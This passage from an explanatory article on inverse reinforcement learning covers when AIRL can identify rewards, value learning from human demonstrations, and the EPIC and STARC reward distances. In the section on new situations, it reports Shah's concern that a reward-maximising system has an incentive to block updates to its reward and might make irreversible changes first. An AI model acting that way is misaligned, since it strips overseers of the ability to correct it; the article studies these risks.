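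In their earlier 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues give their own example in which all states are linked but the rank is too low. The agent can never leave state 1 or state 3, and from state 2 it moves to each of the three states with probability one third. They conclude that AIRL can't recover a disentangled reward there, but that depends on which actions are available in state 2. If there are three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, comparing them forces the potential to be equal in all three states, and the reward is identifiable. If there is only one action, with a random outcome, nothing about the reward can be learned from the expert's behaviour. P is the same in both cases, so no test based on P alone can distinguish them.

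Zhang and colleagues also argue that large environments almost always pass their test. They draw each row of P uniformly at random from all possible sets of transition probabilities. One singular value of P − I is always zero, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. From this, they infer that AIRL's poor transfer results come from the reinforcement learning method used in training, not from AIRL itself. This doesn't follow, because passing the test does not make a reward identifiable.

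Cao and colleagues' condition gives better grounds for a similar conclusion. If an environment has two actions, each with randomly drawn transition probabilities, there are |S| equations for the |S| unknown potentials, and usually only constant potentials solve them. Demonstrations in such an environment will therefore usually identify a state-only reward, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' success on random 16-state problems. But real environments have much more structure. An agent in a maze can only move to a neighbouring position, whereas in a fully random environment it can jump from any state to any other. Zhang and colleagues extend their argument to environments with some impossible moves, but in their maze simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the walls got wider.

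### Adding information

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, and the model included the cost of a new one. The anchor's reward, the policy and the dynamics together determine every other reward, even when outcomes are random and rewards depend on the action.

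Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in a new environment. Their warning matters more for transfer, because a wrong anchor adds the kind of shaping that causes problems when the dynamics change.

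Another option is to watch the expert in a second environment. In the three-state example, the expert in the changed environment would favour *a* under the ground-truth reward and *b* under the alternative. If the reward is state-only, the two policies together determine it up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to recover the reward, even when it depends on the action. The expert must pursue the same reward in both, and the environments must differ sufficiently in their dynamics or discount factors. More precisely, any change to the reward that is potential shaping in both environments must come from a constant potential in at least one. They warn that if the environments only just meet this requirement, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

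*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The method estimates how much each available environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It first uses the environments in rotation, then repeatedly selects the most informative one for the next demonstration.

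Villin and colleagues prove that, after this initial rotation, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. In other environments, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives, because good behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that cannot be inferred from the available ones. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantees hold with an additional error.

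They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments, then evaluated it on 1,000 new ones. In one kind of training set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other, some differed much more than others. The table gives the worst loss relative to the expert, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

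| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial rotation | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rotation throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the benefit in the evenly varied set came from using several environments, while choosing them carefully mattered more in the uneven set. With a single environment, IRL did worse than copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward was no advantage in itself. These results don't test AIRL's state-only version, because the IRL method was not AIRL and its reward could depend on actions.

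In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered aimlessly there, which showed the learner that all the positions within reach were worth the same.

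## Does AIRL support learning human values from demonstrations?

AIRL only partly supports the idea that human values can be learned from demonstrations. At best, it shows that an algorithm can recover a reward from a demonstrator when we already know how that demonstrator makes choices, and that the reward can still work when the environment changes. It doesn't show that people make choices that way, and it provides no way to check a learned reward when nobody knows the correct one.

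### The value-learning argument

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described the basic idea in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview. An AI system would look at what people do and say, work out what they care about, and adopt that as its goal. Nobody would have to write the goal down. The plan works only if four things are true:

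1. People's behaviour reveals what they value.
2. An algorithm can recover those values as a reward function.
3. The reward still gives the right guidance in new situations.
4. Somebody can check the reward before a powerful system acts on it.

AIRL bears on recovering the reward and on using it in new situations.

Alignment researchers mostly treated AIRL as a good example of current methods. Tucker and colleagues called it state of the art when they adapted it to video games. In 2020 a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, Shah's weekly summary of research, wrote that AIRL made it possible to "learn general behaviors". In another issue that year, Shah wrote that one might hope to use AIRL to adapt an AI system to its user, but that it needs too much data. Shah did not mention AIRL in the 2018 interview or in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, though both were largely about IRL.

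### Does behaviour reveal what people value?

Shah gives the example of a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically at the end and misses a paper deadline. An algorithm that assumes the student acts optimally might infer that graduate students like missing deadlines. The assumption also prevents an AI system from outperforming people, because the best behaviour under the inferred reward is whatever they were already doing.

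AIRL allows for random mistakes, which an agent trained on its reward could then avoid, but not for mistakes that people make regularly. Suppose someone can have a meal they value at 2 now or one they value at 3 a step later, but is so short-sighted that each step of delay halves a meal's appeal. The later meal then seems worth only 1.5, so they usually take the nearer one. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would normally infer that the nearer meal is better, and more demonstrations would strengthen the error. An agent trained on that reward would then choose the worse meal even when both were equally close.

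Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed this kind of error in a 2023 paper on misspecification, meaning a wrong assumption about how demonstrators turn their values into behaviour. They worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model, including the entropy-regularised one that AIRL uses, before the inferred reward goes wrong. With any of these models, assuming the wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward wrong.

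One might hope to infer people's biases together with their values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in a paper presented in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one:

- a planner that always chooses best, with reward R;
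- a planner that always chooses worst, with reward −R;
- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this policy, with any reward at all.

Shah gives the example of a choice between an apple and an orange. Someone who takes the apple may like apples, or may like oranges and always choose the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd pairs of preferences and ways of choosing are about as simple as the true pair.

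This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by potential shaping, because the inferred reward can be the exact opposite of the true one, whereas potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in the original environment. Watching the person in a second environment doesn't help, since someone who always chooses the worst action will do so there too.

The inferred reward also depends on which options the algorithm assumes the demonstrator had. Shah illustrates this with evolution. If IRL assumes that evolution could only choose among mutations, it would probably infer that evolution maximises reproductive fitness. If it assumes that evolution could have created any organism at once, the millions of years evolution took to produce humans would suggest that it was pursuing something else.

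Shah responds to the impossibility result by arguing that people infer each other's goals all the time, so some workable set of assumptions must exist. People may do this by assuming that others think much as they do, which would explain why they find it harder with people from other cultures. An algorithm could likewise assume that people choose well when the consequences are obvious and less well as tasks become more complex.

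Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tested a version of this in 2019. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and inferred the reward alongside it. The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds, each with one of five biases: two forms of inconsistent discounting over time, overconfidence, underconfidence and short-sightedness. The researchers assumed that a demonstrator used the same planner in every grid. In one version, they also assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to plan optimally and then let it adjust to the observed behaviour. In the other, they assumed that they knew the true reward in half the grids and used those grids to learn the bias.

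They judged each inferred reward by planning perfectly with it and measuring the true reward that resulted. Shah reported on AXRP that, without either further assumption, the average was about zero, roughly what a random reward would earn. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest, a neural network's tendency to find simple solutions was not enough. With either assumption, the method did slightly better than assuming that the demonstrator was optimal or made only random errors. Knowing half the rewards helped only a little more than assuming near-optimal behaviour.

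Even this small advantage appeared only when every method used the neural-network planner, which introduced substantial errors. A method that assumes random errors doesn't need such a planner and would do better without it. The experiment therefore shows that learning biases is possible in simple cases, but not that it works better than the kind of assumption AIRL makes. By 2020 Shah mostly accepted the defence that this assumption gives every action some probability and better actions more, and that this may be all one can safely say about people. A method that relies on it would still treat people's regular mistakes as preferences.

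People may also demonstrate strategically. The Alignment Newsletter describes work by Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues on a system that infers several people's preferences and combines them. If the system acts far more often than people demonstrate, any non-trivial way of combining the preferences gives someone a reason to misrepresent theirs. But if people demonstrate a lot and the system acts only briefly, they mostly do best by behaving normally.

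### Would the reward hold in new situations?

The AIRL transfer tests changed a wall or a robot's legs but kept the goal the same, so the agent had to find a new way to reach it. With human values, a new situation may also change which goals are worth pursuing.

Shah gives the example of a future in which people can copy themselves as software. Most people who believe in equality today would give everyone one vote. Applied literally, that rule would let one person decide every election by making millions of copies. People have not thought through what they would want in such a world, so their present behaviour can't reveal it. Even recovering the reward perfectly under the conditions in the previous section would not help, because those conditions assume that a fixed reward already covers the new situation.

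The system could keep updating its reward as people change, but Shah sees two difficulties. A system maximising its current reward has an incentive to prevent the update, since it would score worse on that reward afterwards. It might also make irreversible changes before anyone discovers that the reward was out of date.

In 2018, Shah concluded that IRL is useful for getting decent behaviour in the short term, such as a household robot that learns not to break vases, but that nobody should infer a reward and then optimise it over the long term. The 2019 work on biases was motivated by the belief that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and that the task was to give it the right one. By the 2020 interview, Shah no longer agreed with that motivation and was fairly confident that optimising a reward learned only from behaviour would fail.

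Shah preferred a system that tries to help, asks when it is unsure and leaves people in control. If asked to design a city, it might read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. Shah expected that inference from watching people do the task would make up much less than a fifth of the work.

### Can anyone check a learned reward?

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can look bad in this test if the training method fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can look good if its faults don't affect behaviour in the test. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the error doesn't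 show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

They propose comparing two reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. If shaping has subtracted Φ(s) from the reward, the term −R(s,A,S′) adds it back. The term γR(s′,A,S′) cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

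The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The Pearson distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change this value.

The choice of transitions can greatly change the EPIC distance, as Fu and colleagues' example of laps from S through A or B shows. The two rewards compared are the ground-truth reward and the shaped reward that gives +1 for action *a* and −1 for action *b*. If all states and actions have equal weight in the first step, the distance is 0 over the transitions possible in the original environment and 1 over those possible after the actions swap effects. An equal mixture of both sets of transitions gives 0.71. EPIC can therefore indicate a transfer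 failure, but only if the coverage distribution includes the transitions on which the reward fails.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the amount of reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. If the true reward is R and the agent follows the best policy for another reward at distance D, its regret is at most

16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of R, and K is large if the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the two optimal policies often make. The bound holds for any dynamics, but it is loose. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, like Fu and colleagues' random ones, K can be as high as 1,024 under uniform coverage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is then 163,840 times ‖R‖₂D.

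Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in the maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer test. They compared AIRL with two methods that use more direct information: regression, which trains a network to predict the true reward of each transition, and preference comparison, which learns from judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. A program with access to the true reward supplied the reward labels and the judgements. The distances below were computed on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, and the scores are returns under the true reward, so higher is better.

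| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparison | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL trained along with its rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly, even in the original maze, so the moved wall can't be the main cause. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original policy made but not for those an untrained policy makes. Fu and colleagues had reported the same difficulty. This is a serious concern for learning human values, because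 nobody could have told from the successful imitation that the rewards were bad.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AIRL's potential, because Gleave and colleagues were testing measures of distance between reward functions, not learning methods. They tuned the settings for regression and preference comparison but left AIRL's mostly at their defaults, although they ran AIRL five times and kept the best result. In the original paper, state-only AIRL came within half a point of the ground truth on this transfer test, compared with a gap of 16 points in this experiment.

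They also designed a reward to get a misleadingly low score on the distance measures. It matches the ground truth everywhere except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so with random coverage the EPIC distance was only 0.017, lower than for regression. Policies trained on this reward scored about −30. With the mixed coverage, the distance rose to 0.40, which revealed the problem.

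In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, object to EPIC's regret bound itself. A loss of 1 point is trivial if the best and worst policies differ by 1,000 points, but disastrous if they differ by 1.1. EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward function, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward. For example, two reward functions might assign the same huge rewards to transitions that can never happen and opposite small rewards to all the transitions that can. Their EPIC distance would be close to 0, yet the best policy under one would be the worst under the other.

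Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). As well as shaping, these remove any change that moves reward between the possible next states of an action without altering its average. They then rescale both rewards to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. If J₁ and J₂ are the total rewards a policy earns under R₁ and R₂, and R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

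J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂)

for some constant U that is the same for all rewards in that environment. The loss is now relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

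STARC depends on the environment's dynamics, which is a drawback when evaluating a method meant to learn rewards that transfer to new dynamics. In the three-state example in the previous section, the ground-truth and alternative rewards have a STARC distance of exactly 0 in the original environment because they rank all policies identically there. After the dynamics change, they favour opposite actions. Their EPIC distance with uniform coverage is 0.94. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will operate, which is sensible if those dynamics are known in advance.

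STARC can also be hard to estimate in larger problems. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original.

Both distances need a trusted reward to compare against, and none exists for human values. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, on the grounds that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. This could catch errors peculiar to one method, but not an error that all the methods share, such as mistaking a human bias for a preference.

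### Demonstrations in practice

AIRL's need for data is a problem even for modest uses. In the maze experiment, AIRL received 100,000 steps of expert behaviour, far more than an ordinary user would supply to teach a robot their preferences.

Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert and colleagues proposed asking people for more specific information than demonstrations of a whole task. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of water too close to a laptop because it has no concept of how close the laptop is. A person guides the arm from near the laptop to further away a few times, and a network learns the missing concept from those movements. The robot then learns how much the concept matters. In simulated tests, this worked better than a deep IRL method that had to learn the concept from whole-task demonstrations.

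Language-model developers have relied heavily on preference comparison, which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. In this method, a person compares two answers, and a reward model learns to score the one the person preferred higher. Developers also train models on written descriptions of how they should behave, although the original appeal of value learning was that nobody would have to write the goal down.

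Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because they can cover bad behaviour as well as good. An expert in the maze never shows what happens in the wrong corner, whereas a person can easily say that one poor attempt is worse than another. But choosing between two answers is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. If people regularly choose confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, the reward model will learn to score the confident wrong answers higher.
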